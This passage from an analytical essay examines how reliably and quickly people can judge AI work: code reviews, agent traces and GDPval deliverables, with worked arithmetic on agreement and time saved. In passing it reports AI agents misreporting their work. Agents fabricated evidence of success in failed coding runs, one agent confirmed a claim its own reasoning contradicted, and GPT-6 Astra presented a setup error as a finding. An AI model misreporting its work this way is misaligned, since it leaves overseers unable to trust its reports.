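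A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), found less sign of decline in the comments the same reviewers did write. It measured how varied the wording was, how often comments referred to specific code, and whether they suggested an action. None of these measures fell steadily with experience. This is some evidence against a general loss of care, although a reviewer who has stopped paying attention may write no comments at all.

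Other records point to more human oversight. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that over half of the agent-written changes that projects merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 this share had fallen to about 14%, much the same as for human-written changes. Both trends could be real if more changes now get a review but each review is less thorough. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if the person who started the agent counts as a reviewer, but less if that person counts as the author.

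Reviewers describe a heavier burden. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and analysed 2,590 survey responses from others there. In the survey, they asked people who had reviewed code before AI-assisted coding what had changed since.

| Experience | Reported an increase | Reported a decrease or disagreed |
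|---|---|---|
| Changes that were too large | 60% | 13% |
| Difficulty keeping up with reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Feeling mentally drained by reviewing | 56% | 24% |
| Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Changes merged before they could review them | 19% | 14% |

All but the last of these differences were statistically significant. Interviewees described changes that went through without the review they wanted to give, but the survey doesn't show that this had become more common. The stronger complaint is that people review too much, too quickly. Some of the extra work comes from authors who haven't understood their own submissions. Of the respondents, 49% said authors were now more often unable to explain a change, while 26% said less often.

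Respondents who used AI to review code reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. Even so, most respondents who answered questions about these tools said that AI had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%).

These are all self-reports, and many depend on respondents' memories of what reviewing used to be like. Only about 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, and those with strong feelings about reviewing may have been more likely to respond. The survey is good evidence that many reviewers feel overloaded, but it doesn't measure how many bugs they miss as a result.

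In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 1.02 million pull requests and found that reviews involving AI agents reached decisions faster in some groups of projects, but were no better in quality. They judged quality by warning signs, such as a missing description or more than 500 changed lines, not by missed bugs. Because projects tended to use agents on larger changes, some of these signs may reflect the changes agents were given rather than how well they reviewed them.

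### Choosing between two programs

People who compare code do fairly well when it is short and they can test it. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had 18 developers compare pairs of short programs. The researchers determined which program was correct by running tests, which was more efficient by counting processor instructions, and which was safer by using a security scanner. Three developers judged each pair, taking 7.8 minutes each on average. The researchers used the majority verdict and counted "equal" as half right.

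| Property | Accuracy | Judged equal | Accuracy when they chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 19% | 93% |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 11% | 78% |
| Security | 59.7% | 74% | 87% |

The last column follows from the other two and changes how the security results should be interpreted. The developers seldom preferred the unsafe program. They mostly saw no difference, yet none of them described their confidence as low. If they had been unable to answer "equal", many of their choices would have been nearly random, and a reward model could not have distinguished those from real preferences.

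Telling raters where to look can make comparing code easier. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), 73 people chose between short Python programs with a note on how the two differed, for example in how heavily they were commented. Even at this length, each pair took 23 minutes of labour, which the researchers priced at $6.10 using California's minimum wage. Such notes work well for questions of taste, but with a large change someone first has to find the differences that matter.

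Another way is to let raters run the code. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), two experienced programmers rejudged 470 pairs by trying out both programs for up to ten minutes per pair. They agreed with each other 83.2% of the time, which would imply an accuracy of about 91% if their errors were independent. One agreed with the original voters 80% of the time, and the other 86%. Many of the disagreements were about how two working programs handled inputs or error messages, where there may be no right answer.

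Running the code also lets people judge outputs that are too long to read in the time available. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes 6,858 comparisons of AI-built websites, in which users tried both sites and voted for one. The researchers kept only votes from people who had spent between one and ten minutes on the sites. A few minutes is enough to notice a broken button, but just clicking around a site won't reveal that it stores passwords unprotected or that its code will be hard to extend.

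Such hidden faults are common, even in code that passes its tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 agent-written changes without being told who or what had written them. The changes in the main analysis had all passed automated tests, but roughly half would not have been good enough to merge, after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem. A rater who relied on tests alone would have missed all of these faults. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

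The adjustment for noise was large. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68%. These changes averaged about 17 lines, so length can't explain the refusals. The maintainers had no access to the usual automated checks, and their projects' standards may have changed over time. Many refusals were probably close calls, since the maintainers considered these changes 90% of the way to acceptable on average. Comparisons would avoid any of this noise that comes from some maintainers being stricter than others.

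METR also checked whether seeing the same problem repeatedly, with a different solution each time, made maintainers harsher or more lenient. It found no trend, but the data are too noisy to rule out a fall in the acceptance rate of about five percentage points per round. Even a stable acceptance rate would not prove that the maintainers' accuracy was stable.

### Two large changes to one codebase

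None of these studies had people compare two large changes to the same codebase. A rater doing so needs to learn the codebase and the problem only once, but has to work out the consequences of each change separately. The second change takes less work to review if both edit the same few functions in similar ways, because the rater can study one and then read only the differences. But if a website shows customers the wrong balance, one candidate might rewrite how the database stores payments while the other changes how the page adds them up. The two changes might share almost no files, and a careful comparison would then take nearly as long as two full reviews.

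File order could also affect which candidate wins. Suppose one candidate has a serious bug and the other a minor one. A rater who finds the serious bug chooses correctly, a rater who finds only the minor one chooses wrongly, and a rater who finds neither tosses a coin. If the rater finds the serious bug with probability s and the minor one with probability m, independently, then

accuracy = s + (1 − s)(1 − m)/2

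In Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, participants found 57% of bugs in the first file and 40% in the last. At those rates, a rater comparing a code change that has a serious bug with one that has a minor bug would choose correctly 70% of the time if the serious bug is in the first file and the minor one is in the last. If the positions are reversed, accuracy would fall to 53%, barely better than guessing. Both figures assume that the rater guesses after finding neither bug.

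A developer could show each rater the files in a different order, so that no file is always last. Swapping which candidate comes first would not achieve this, because each candidate's files would still appear in the same order. Shuffling all the files individually would separate files that make sense only together, so it would probably be better to shuffle groups of related files.

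## Reading the step-by-step records of AI agents

An AI agent's trace shows how the agent produced a result, such as a code change, as well as the result itself. For each step, the trace typically gives the agent's stated reasoning, the command or click it issued, and the response it received. Some systems divide a task among several agents, such as a planner, a searcher and a checker, and their traces include the messages the agents sent each other. People read traces to decide whether the agent completed its task and, if it didn't, where it went wrong.

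### How a mistake hides in a trace

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failed traces averaging 156 steps. In one 223-step trace, a user wanted a three-day trip to Fort Lauderdale for at most $1,200. At step 72, a search returned nightly rates for places to stay. The lodging agent recorded them as two-night totals, and the system chose a place at $317. A checking agent approved the budget and later rechecked the lodging without catching the error. Near the end, the managing agent corrected a separate $100 error in the food budget but left the $317 unchanged. Two nights actually cost $634 and the flights cost $596, so lodging and flights alone came to $1,230, which was over the budget.

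The final itinerary gave no lodging price, so nobody could have found this mistake by reading the result alone. The search results did not show whether the prices were per night. To find the mistake, a rater had to know the test environment's pricing rule and apply it to a note the agent had made almost 150 steps before the end.

When an agent makes an error, the first clear sign of it often appears many steps later. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used human labels for 619 failed runs by agents that operate a desktop computer. The median delay between an error and the first clear sign of it was 17 steps. In 60% of the runs where a clear sign appeared, it appeared only at the final step. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. Half of the runs had gone decisively wrong by step 7, but the first visible sign typically came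 around step 16. One agent's command to change folders failed silently at step 2. The agent then built a whole website in the wrong folder, and no error message appeared until step 23.

Raters may also need information that the trace doesn't contain. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had experts label 184 failed traces for a dataset called Who&When. If an agent had searched the web, the experts had to visit each site to learn whether it lacked the information or the agent had overlooked it. The traces recorded what each agent wrote but not the instructions and context it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined the traces and concluded that in at least 21% of cases, nobody could reliably identify the cause of the failure from the outputs alone.

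### Time per trace

The three Who&When experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on their labels, or about 27 minutes of labour per trace. They first divided the traces equally, then discussed uncertain cases and checked each other's work. The total includes those later rounds, so the first reading must have taken less than 27 minutes per trace on average. About two thirds of the traces had ten steps or fewer, but the experts still marked 15% to 30% of their own labels as uncertain.

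In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts each labelled every step of 289 traces. They took about 14 minutes per trace when the traces averaged 8 steps and 31 minutes when they averaged 33, so each extra step added about 41 seconds. At that rate, a trace of 156 steps would take nearly two hours.

The *LongRCA Bench* raters typically took only 30 to 40 minutes per trace. They had less to do because they needed to find one step instead of labelling every step, and a model's factual summaries helped them navigate. But they probably did not read everything. Travel-planning traces made up 60% of the collection, and the middle third of these by length ran from about 130,000 to 186,000 characters. At six characters per word and 250 words per minute, reading one takes 86 to 124 minutes, so a rater could read a quarter to a half of it in the time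 they typically took. Much of a trace is repetitive tool output that a rater can safely skip, but that output may contain the evidence for a mistake.

### Agreement on where an agent went wrong

The *LongRCA Bench* raters were 22 graduate students in computer science. For each trace, they had to name the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agents never repaired. Separately, they had to name the role most responsible for the failure, such as the planner or the lodging agent. At least two students labelled each of 294 traces, which gives 310 pairs of labels to compare.

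| Result for two raters of the same trace | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same responsible role | 66.1% |
| Same step | 40.3% |
| Steps no more than five apart | 50.3% |
| Steps more than 20 apart | 38.1% |

Of the 185 pairs that named different steps, only 31 named steps within five of each other. When two raters blamed different roles, the steps they chose were a median of 42 apart, so they had probably picked different mistakes.

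Chance accounts for some of the agreement on roles, because each trace has only a few roles and some are blamed far more often than others. Two raters who guessed in proportion to the final labels for each type of task would agree about 30% of the time, so kappa is roughly 0.5. For steps, chance agreement is close to zero, so kappa is about 0.4.

The step figure also limits how accurate the raters can have been. If they err independently and each finds the right step with probability p, they agree at least p² of the time, so

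p ≤ √0.403 ≈ 0.63

The typical rater therefore found the right step at most 63% of the time, if there was a single right step to find.

Fatigue is probably not the main reason the students disagreed. Each student labelled about 61 traces in the main round, which took 30 to 40 hours. Even so, the students agreed on the exact step more often than in an earlier practice round on 100 other traces, where agreement was 24.7%. Practice seems to have helped, although the practice traces may have been harder.

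A better explanation is that failed traces contain many mistakes. For *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three computer science students marked every error in 50 failed traces and found 381, or 7.6 per trace. Only one error per trace was the critical one, and the agents later repaired 62% of the others. Agreement (kappa) was 0.54 on whether a step contained an error and 0.38 on what became of the error afterwards. To find the critical error, a rater has to make both judgments and then decide which of the unrepaired errors caused the failure.

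The definition of a decisive error leaves room for judgment too. In Who&When, an error is decisive if correcting it, and having everything after it go right, would have turned the failure into a success. Raters had to pick the earliest such error. Taken literally, this rule would often select the first mistake of any kind, even a harmless one, because a run usually succeeds if every later step goes right. *LongRCA Bench* avoids much of this problem by excluding repaired errors. Raters still have to imagine how the corrected run would have gone, since they don't normally rerun the agent.

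### Judging the result or the steps

Raters seem to agree much more often about whether an agent completed its task. Hu and colleagues gave their raters a list of pass-or-fail requirements for each task and rules about what counts as evidence. For example, an agent's final claim that it sent an email counts only if an action, a tool's output or a screenshot supports it. The rule is sensible because Zhao and colleagues found that agents fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed coding runs.

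A second rater independently judged 30% of the traces from three of the agents.

| Agent | Agreement on full completion | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 97.7% | 0.88 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 89.2% | 0.77 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 98.6% | 0.86 |

Raw agreement is inflated here because these agents nearly always failed or, in EvoCUA's case, failed more often than not. For OpenCUA, the two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement. The first two rows also match, to rounding, the figures that Hu and colleagues report elsewhere for agreement between people and a model judge. That could be a coincidence, but the table may not actually measure agreement between people.

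Even with these doubts, it makes sense that the result would be easier to judge than the process. A rater with a list of requirements knows what to look for and can stop after finding that the agent put the events in the wrong calendar, while a rater looking for the decisive error has to search the whole trace and weigh the mistakes against each other. The two studies used different agents, tasks and raters, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Hu and colleagues' raters also marked the step that caused each failure, but the paper reports their agreement only on completion. Agreement figures for both questions on the same traces would have allowed a much better comparison.

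Judging only the result can also miss bad work. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which one agent questioned others to identify a character actor. It asked the same vague question twice, and eight rounds of searching produced Charlie Chaplin and Marlon Brando. A better question led to the right answer, Bill McCutcheon. When the first agent asked the other to confirm that McCutcheon was an actor, the other agent called him a "software engineer" in its reasoning but replied yes. A reward based only on the final answer would reinforce the wasted searches and the faulty check along with the good question.

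Raters who judge an agent's steps need a rule for mistakes that the agent fixes. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful coding runs had recovered from at least one error. A rater who marks down every mistake would penalise most successful runs, while one who ignores repaired mistakes would treat a run with many of them the same as a run with none. If the instructions don't include a rule, two careful raters may disagree even though neither missed anything.

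### Starting from a model's draft

Reading traces takes so long that some projects have a model label them first. Zhao and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to draft labels and cite evidence for each of 1,794 coding traces, which totaled more than 63,000 steps. Two people then independently reviewed each trace in full, checked the evidence and decided on the final labels. For the failed runs, kappa between the two reviewers was between 0.78 and 0.94, depending on the label.

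That is far higher than in *LongRCA Bench*, but both reviewers had seen the same draft. People tend to stay close to a suggestion they have already seen, an effect called anchoring. Suppose each reviewer keeps the draft without really checking it on a share a of traces. Both do so on a² of the traces, where they agree automatically. On the rest, at least one of them makes an independent judgment, and they agree with probability g:

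agreement = a² + (1 − a²) × g

If g is 0.40, as it is for exact steps in *LongRCA Bench*, reviewers who accepted 80% of the drafts without checking them would agree 78% of the time. That agreement rate would reach the low end of Zhao and colleagues' range, but the reviewers would be no better at finding errors unless the drafts were better than their own judgments.

There is no direct evidence that these reviewers were that careless. Their failed runs had a median of only 27 steps, which would make agreement easier. A good draft can also raise agreement legitimately by pointing both reviewers to an error they would otherwise have missed. The kappa figures don't show which of these explanations is right.

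Qi and colleagues tried to measure anchoring. For a benchmark of 486 failed traces, they gave raters proposals from three models and details of which tests or requirements the agent had failed. Three raters labelled each trace, and the majority's choice became the final label. The researchers then checked how often each model's proposed step matched the final label.

| Model that proposed the step | Match on customer-service traces | Match on coding traces |
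|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.5% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.8% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.2% | 55.8% |

They point out that no single model consistently determined the labels. But the table would look much the same if raters had adopted whichever of the three proposals sounded most convincing. Labels could also closely match a model's proposal because the model was right. Without a group of raters who worked from the trace alone, we can learn little about anchoring from these figures.

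Pairs of raters agreed on the critical step 91.2% of the time for the customer-service traces, which averaged 29 steps, and 66.7% for the coding traces, which averaged 120. The coding figure overstates agreement because the researchers kept only the 86 of 110 labelled traces on which at least two of the three raters chose the same step. Counting the other 24 as complete disagreement lowers the figure to about 52%. That is not far above the 40% in *LongRCA Bench*, even though these raters had three proposals and the test results to help them.

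A project could test for anchoring by giving some raters a draft that names a plausible but wrong step and others no draft. If the first group chose that step much more often, the draft would be the likely cause. With 100 traces per group at 30 to 40 minutes each, this would take 100 to 130 hours, less than half the 346 hours that In and colleagues' experts spent on 289 traces.

### When several readings are reasonable

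Some disagreement comes from different rules about blame. Chen and colleagues assign a failure to the point where recovery stops being possible. If one agent invents a fact and another is supposed to check it, they blame the checker for letting it through. *LongRCA Bench* instead labels the step that introduced the error. In the Fort Lauderdale trip, it labels the lodging agent's note at step 73, while Chen and colleagues would probably blame the checking agent's approval. Both answers are useful to a developer, who could fix either agent.

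Chen and colleagues report first-round agreement of 0.64 on the step and 0.72 on the agent, using a measure similar to kappa. They also say they divided the traces evenly among three raters for that round. If each trace went to only one rater, there would be no second label to compare, so it is unclear which traces the agreement figures cover.

In and colleagues go further and argue that a failure often has no single correct explanation. An expert who thinks an agent should have searched the web first will object to different steps than one who is happy for it to start by writing code. The researchers let their three experts flag as many steps as they liked. Of the steps that anyone flagged, all three flagged 16.2%, two flagged 27.8%, and only one flagged the remaining 56.1%.

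The example is persuasive, but the numbers could be similar if experts just missed errors. Suppose there is one true list of errors and each of three experts notices any given error 40% of the time. Of the errors that at least one expert notices, 55% would be flagged by one expert, 37% by two and 8% by all three. If some errors are also easier to spot than others, these figures could be even closer to the reported ones. The low agreement therefore doesn't show how many of the readings were legitimate.

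Showing each expert the steps that the others flagged, with their reasons, would help to separate oversights, where the expert says "I missed that", from real differences of opinion, where the expert still thinks the step was fine. When OpenAI's researchers discussed their verdicts on short summaries in this way, most of their disagreements disappeared. In *LongRCA Bench*, two experts reviewed the conflicting labels, and the final check excluded only 60 of 1,200 traces for unresolved ambiguity or other defects. That suggests one answer is usually defensible under a fixed rule, though a different rule might have led to a different answer.

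A developer fixing an agent can keep all the steps that raters flagged and start with those that most raters chose, as In and colleagues recommend. Training on a single flagged step per record is riskier, because it treats one rater's view of the failure as fact.

### From one trace to two

All of these studies had people judge traces one at a time, so they give only indirect evidence about comparisons. In many pairs, the result would settle the matter. Of Zhao and colleagues' coding runs, 34% succeeded. If two runs at the same task succeed independently at that rate, exactly one of them succeeds in

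2 × 0.34 × 0.66 ≈ 45%

of pairs. The real share would be lower, because both runs tend to succeed on easy tasks and fail on hard ones. In more than half of all pairs, then, the rater would have to choose between two successes or, more often, two failures.

Those comparisons would be slow because the rater has to follow each run separately, as with two large code changes. At the *LongRCA Bench* pace, reading both traces would take 60 to 80 minutes. A rater who finds the decisive error in a single trace 63% of the time would find the decisive errors in both about 40% of the time.

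When comparing two runs, a rater could reasonably prefer the agent that got further, or the one that admitted failure instead of inventing a result, without knowing exactly where either went wrong. Seeing the runs side by side might also make a mistake easier to find, since one agent may have read a price correctly while the other misread it. A project could save time by first checking results against fixed requirements, then asking people to compare the steps only when both runs succeeded or both failed.

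## Professional work that takes an hour or more to judge

Most people who use an AI agent at work never read its trace and have to judge from the finished spreadsheet, slide deck or report whether it is good enough to use. Giving the job to a model saves labour only if checking the result takes much less time than doing the work. *GDPval* gives figures for the time spent on checking and on doing the work.

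### How the experts compared deliverables

OpenAI asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into tasks. Each task has a request, often some reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote for a client. The prices are in a spreadsheet, but the quote must also meet World Health Organization standards that the account manager has to look up. A grader needs to know both the prices and the standards to tell which of two quotes is better.

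For the 220 public tasks, other experts from the same occupation ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables and explained their choices. OpenAI removed model names from the files, but some models may still have been recognisable. Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, and OpenAI's models often used em dashes.

Each model produced three deliverables per task, and three experts graded each one. That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. At an hour per comparison, evaluating one model takes about one person's working year.

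### What 71% agreement means

The experts could call a tie, which complicates the agreement figure. A verdict H counts as 1 if the expert preferred the model's deliverable, 0 if they preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two experts,

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

If one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner, the pair therefore earns half credit. OpenAI averaged these scores over all pairs of experts who had graded the same deliverable, then over deliverables, and got 70.8%. The earlier estimate that these experts are at most about 82% accurate is only rough, because it is based on a choice between two options and experts could also call a tie.

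Agreement by chance is also higher when one side nearly always wins. GPT-4o's deliverables won 12.5% of the time. If there were no ties, two experts who each picked GPT-4o at random at that rate would agree 78% of the time (0.125² + 0.875²). Agreement was highest for the weaker models, although OpenAI points out that their work is also easier to tell apart from a professional's. The average of 71% probably overstates how often experts agree when the two deliverables are closely matched.

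OpenAI also trained a model to do the grading. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, five points less often than they agreed with each other. How much this gap matters depends on how often graders would agree by chance. If they would agree 50% of the time, the automated grader's agreement above chance is about three quarters of the experts'. If they would agree 60% of the time, it is only about half. The grader was based on GPT-5 and agreed less with experts about the work of capable OpenAI models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own outputs. OpenAI does not consider it a full substitute for experts.

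### The time to check and the time to do

Experts took 109 minutes on average to grade a task for the first time. Monitoring software recorded this time, which includes reading the request and any reference files. OpenAI gives the average over all comparisons only as "over an hour". It is presumably lower than 109 minutes because experts who graded the same task again already knew the material.

The experts who submitted the tasks estimated how long each one takes, but nobody timed the work. Several reviewers from the same occupation checked the estimates and corrected errors. The average was 404 minutes, or nearly seven hours. Reviewers can correct an unusual estimate, but not a profession-wide tendency to over- or underestimate hours. The paper is also inconsistent, since its summary statistics for the same 220 tasks give a mean of 9.5 hours and a median of 5.

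The 109 minutes may not be a good estimate of how long it takes to check one deliverable in practice. The graders had at least two to read, while someone checking a model's work has only one. A person who would otherwise have done the job may also already know the client and the files. But the graders could see a professional's version of the same work, which makes a missing section or a wrong total easier to notice.

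### When trying the model first saves time

Suppose an expert asks a model to do a task, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. Let M be the time the model takes, R the time to review its work, H the time for the expert to do the task, and w the model's win rate against professionals. OpenAI's formula is

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

An expert working alone needs H. Trying the model first therefore saves time only if

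w > (M + R) / H

The expert spends 109 minutes on every review and saves 404 minutes whenever the model succeeds. These models took only a few minutes per task, so the expert breaks even on time at a win rate of 27% to 28%. At median wages, a review costs $86 and the task costs $361, so the break-even win rate on cost is about 24%.

The published speeds fit this. The expected times below follow from the formula.

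| Model | Win rate | Expected minutes per task | Speed relative to an expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 | 0.87 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 398 | 1.02 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 373 | 1.08 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 360 | 1.12 |

GPT-4o made experts slower, and o4-mini left their speed roughly unchanged. GPT-5 produced a deliverable about 90 times as fast as an expert, but using it saved the expert only 44 minutes out of 404.

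Retrying the model after a failure does not change the break-even point if each attempt requires another review and has the same chance of success. An expert who keeps trying until the model succeeds would then need (M + R)/w on average, which makes GPT-5 users 1.39 times as fast as experts alone and GPT-4o users less than half as fast. But a model that has failed a task once may well fail again for the same reason, so the formula could underestimate the time needed. OpenAI points out that it could also overestimate the time, since experts can improve their prompts and get quicker at reviewing.

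The break-even depends heavily on H, the time a task takes. If the tasks really average 9.5 hours, it falls to about 20%. For a five-hour task that still takes 109 minutes to review, it is at least 36%, although shorter tasks are probably quicker to review.

Using averages also makes the savings look larger than they are. Models won most often on tasks under two hours and less often as tasks got longer, so the tasks an expert has to redo tend to be long. For example, suppose half the tasks take 120 minutes and the model wins 50% of them, while the other half take 688 minutes and it wins 28%. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39%, as for GPT-5. But the expert now spends an average of 278 minutes per task redoing failures instead of 246, and the saving drops from 44 minutes to about 13.

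### Win rates in 2026

All four models in the table are obsolete. According to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score in February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April, reports wins or ties on 84.9% of comparisons for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

OpenAI's formula counts ties as failures. This seems too strict, because an expert has little reason to redo work as good as their own. The next table uses the same 109 and 404 minutes and ignores the model's running time, since the expert can do something else while waiting.

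| Model and measure of success | Success rate | Expected minutes per task | Speed relative to an expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, wins only | 60% | 271 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, wins or ties | 74% | 214 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.5, wins or ties | 84.9% | 170 | 2.4 |
| A model that never fails | 100% | 109 | 3.7 |

With GPT-5.5, reviewing takes up nearly two thirds of the time an expert still spends on a task. Halving the review time would save 54 minutes per task, almost as much as the 61 minutes that a perfect model would save. Even with a perfect model, experts would be less than four times as fast as before if they still checked everything this carefully.

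The recent win rates are less well documented than the original ones. Brand and Burnham note that the number of judges in later evaluations isn't public. OpenAI's September launch page for GPT-6 Astra lists no *GDPval* score.

Success rates are far lower on the Remote Labor Index, a Center for AI Safety benchmark of real freelance projects such as animations and architectural drawings. Evaluators judged GPT-5.5's work at least as good as a paid professional's on 6.3% of projects, and Claude Fable 5's on 15.8%. But freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on these projects. By the same formula, trying GPT-5.5 first would save time if a review took less than 6.3% of 29 hours, or 1.8 hours. For Fable 5 the limit is 4.6 hours. A low success rate can therefore be acceptable when the work is long and failures are easy to see, as with a video file that won't play. As with *GDPval*, the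 real limits are lower if the models succeed mostly on the shorter projects.

### When the reviewer is wrong

The formula assumes that the reviewer always recognises whether the work is good enough. Suppose instead that the reviewer approves good work with probability a and bad work with probability f, and that each bad deliverable they approve later costs C. Then

expected time = M + R + [w(1 − a) + (1 − w)(1 − f)]H + (1 − w)fC

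With GPT-5.2 Pro's 60% win rate and a reviewer who correctly judges 80% of both good and bad work, the expected time before counting C is 287 minutes per task, which still saves 117 minutes. But the expert uses bad work on 8% of tasks. If each of these mistakes wastes more than about 24 hours on average, trying the model first is a net loss.

Without C, the formula would favour a reviewer who approves everything, since they never redo any work. OpenAI acknowledges that its analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. It also leaves out the possibility that the professional's own work is bad, which would count in the model's favour.

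OpenAI gave GPT-5's losing deliverables to other experts, who rated how serious each failure was.

| Second expert's rating | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| The model's work was actually better | 23% |
| Acceptable, but weaker than the professional's | about 48% |
| Bad or catastrophic | about 29% |

About 3% were rated catastrophic, meaning they would do real harm, such as by giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. The second experts knew that the model had lost, because one of their options was to disagree with the first expert. This may have made them less willing to say that the model's work was better.

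These ratings suggest that the win rate is a poor measure of how often an expert would have to redo the work. GPT-5 failed to win 61% of its comparisons, so at most about 18% of its deliverables were unfit for use (29% of 61%). An expert who redid only those would need about 185 minutes per task and be more than twice as fast as one working alone, rather than 1.12 times as fast. That standard might be reasonable for an internal summary. For a medical report, the catastrophic cases matter more. They could be as many as one deliverable in 55, and the harm from an undetected wrong diagnosis can easily outweigh the time saved.

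### Accuracy and appearance

OpenAI grouped the experts' explanations to see why models lost. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost most often because they hadn't followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly over formatting. Claude did best overall, winning or tying on 47.6% of its deliverables. It stood out for layout and appearance, while GPT-5 stood out for following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 came first only on plain-text tasks, which may be because they have little layout to judge or because they came from different occupations.

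More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. OpenAI then prompted the model to convert its files to images, inspect them and fix any problems. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. The prompt also included instructions to check the work for correctness and avoid padding, so better formatting may explain only part of the gain.

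A preference for tidy work can be legitimate, since a client would be right to reject a slide deck with text running off the page. But appearance takes seconds to judge, while a wrong formula in a spreadsheet may take an hour to find, so an expert short of time could choose the better-looking file and still write a sensible justification. Brand and Burnham say that little is known about what *GDPval* did to make graders think like a paying customer instead of judging surface features. The Remote Labor Index at least tells its evaluators to take the view of a reasonable client. Experience alone may not stop experts from judging surface features, given how much length seems to have influenced the lawyers who compared legal documents.

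### Grading against an employer's standard

A grader can also ask whether the work would be acceptable from an employee. The research group Epoch AI tried this with tasks from its own work in October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had about the same context as a new hire, its own workspace and a Google account, and got one attempt per task without human help.

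In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored work by the share of rubric items it met, using the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% on average. Epoch could hand over a task only if the score were 100%, and it would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it.

Newer models did not change that conclusion. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real Epoch tasks and found that none met the employee standard. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks.

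Models can match professionals on 85% of *GDPval* comparisons and still fail every task at Epoch. The tasks differ, and *GDPval* gives the model everything it needs to know in the request. The grading differs too, because a deliverable can win a *GDPval* comparison with several faults if the other one has worse faults, whereas Epoch's standard requires every item to be met. If a task had ten items and a model met each with a probability of 65%, independently of the others, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time.

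A rubric score can also hide how much a single mistake matters. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A grader who read only the conclusions might have rewarded this as an interesting result. To catch the mistake, a grader had to know how such experiments work and look at the setup.

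People who do the same work regularly are well placed to notice such errors. *Benchmarking Real Work* goes further and proposes that software engineers grade a model on a task they have just finished. The engineer saves a copy of the codebase and a rough specification before starting, and an AI model then turns these into a full specification and grading criteria. Grading takes much less effort than it would for someone starting from scratch, because the engineer already knows the code and the problem. However, the engineer may favour solutions that resemble their own. The method can supply evaluations, but it can't save anyone the 404 minutes, because a person still has to do the task first.

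Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from their tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. They say a person still has to find and fix each mistake in the other tasks. OpenAI's formula assumes that the expert discards a failed deliverable and starts again, but many experts would probably try to correct a report that meets 65% of the requirements.

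## Editing an output instead of choosing between two

An expert who corrects a flawed report reads only one candidate, and produces both a demonstration and an implied comparison between the corrected report and the original. With 10,000-word reports, reading one instead of two saves 40 minutes, so editing is faster than a careful comparison if the changes take less than 40 minutes.

### How an edit implies a preference

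When a rater prefers one of two independently written reports, the reward model's training data doesn't identify which of their hundreds of differences mattered. If an editor instead changes only a wrong growth rate, from 12% to 2%, the original and edited versions differ only in that figure.

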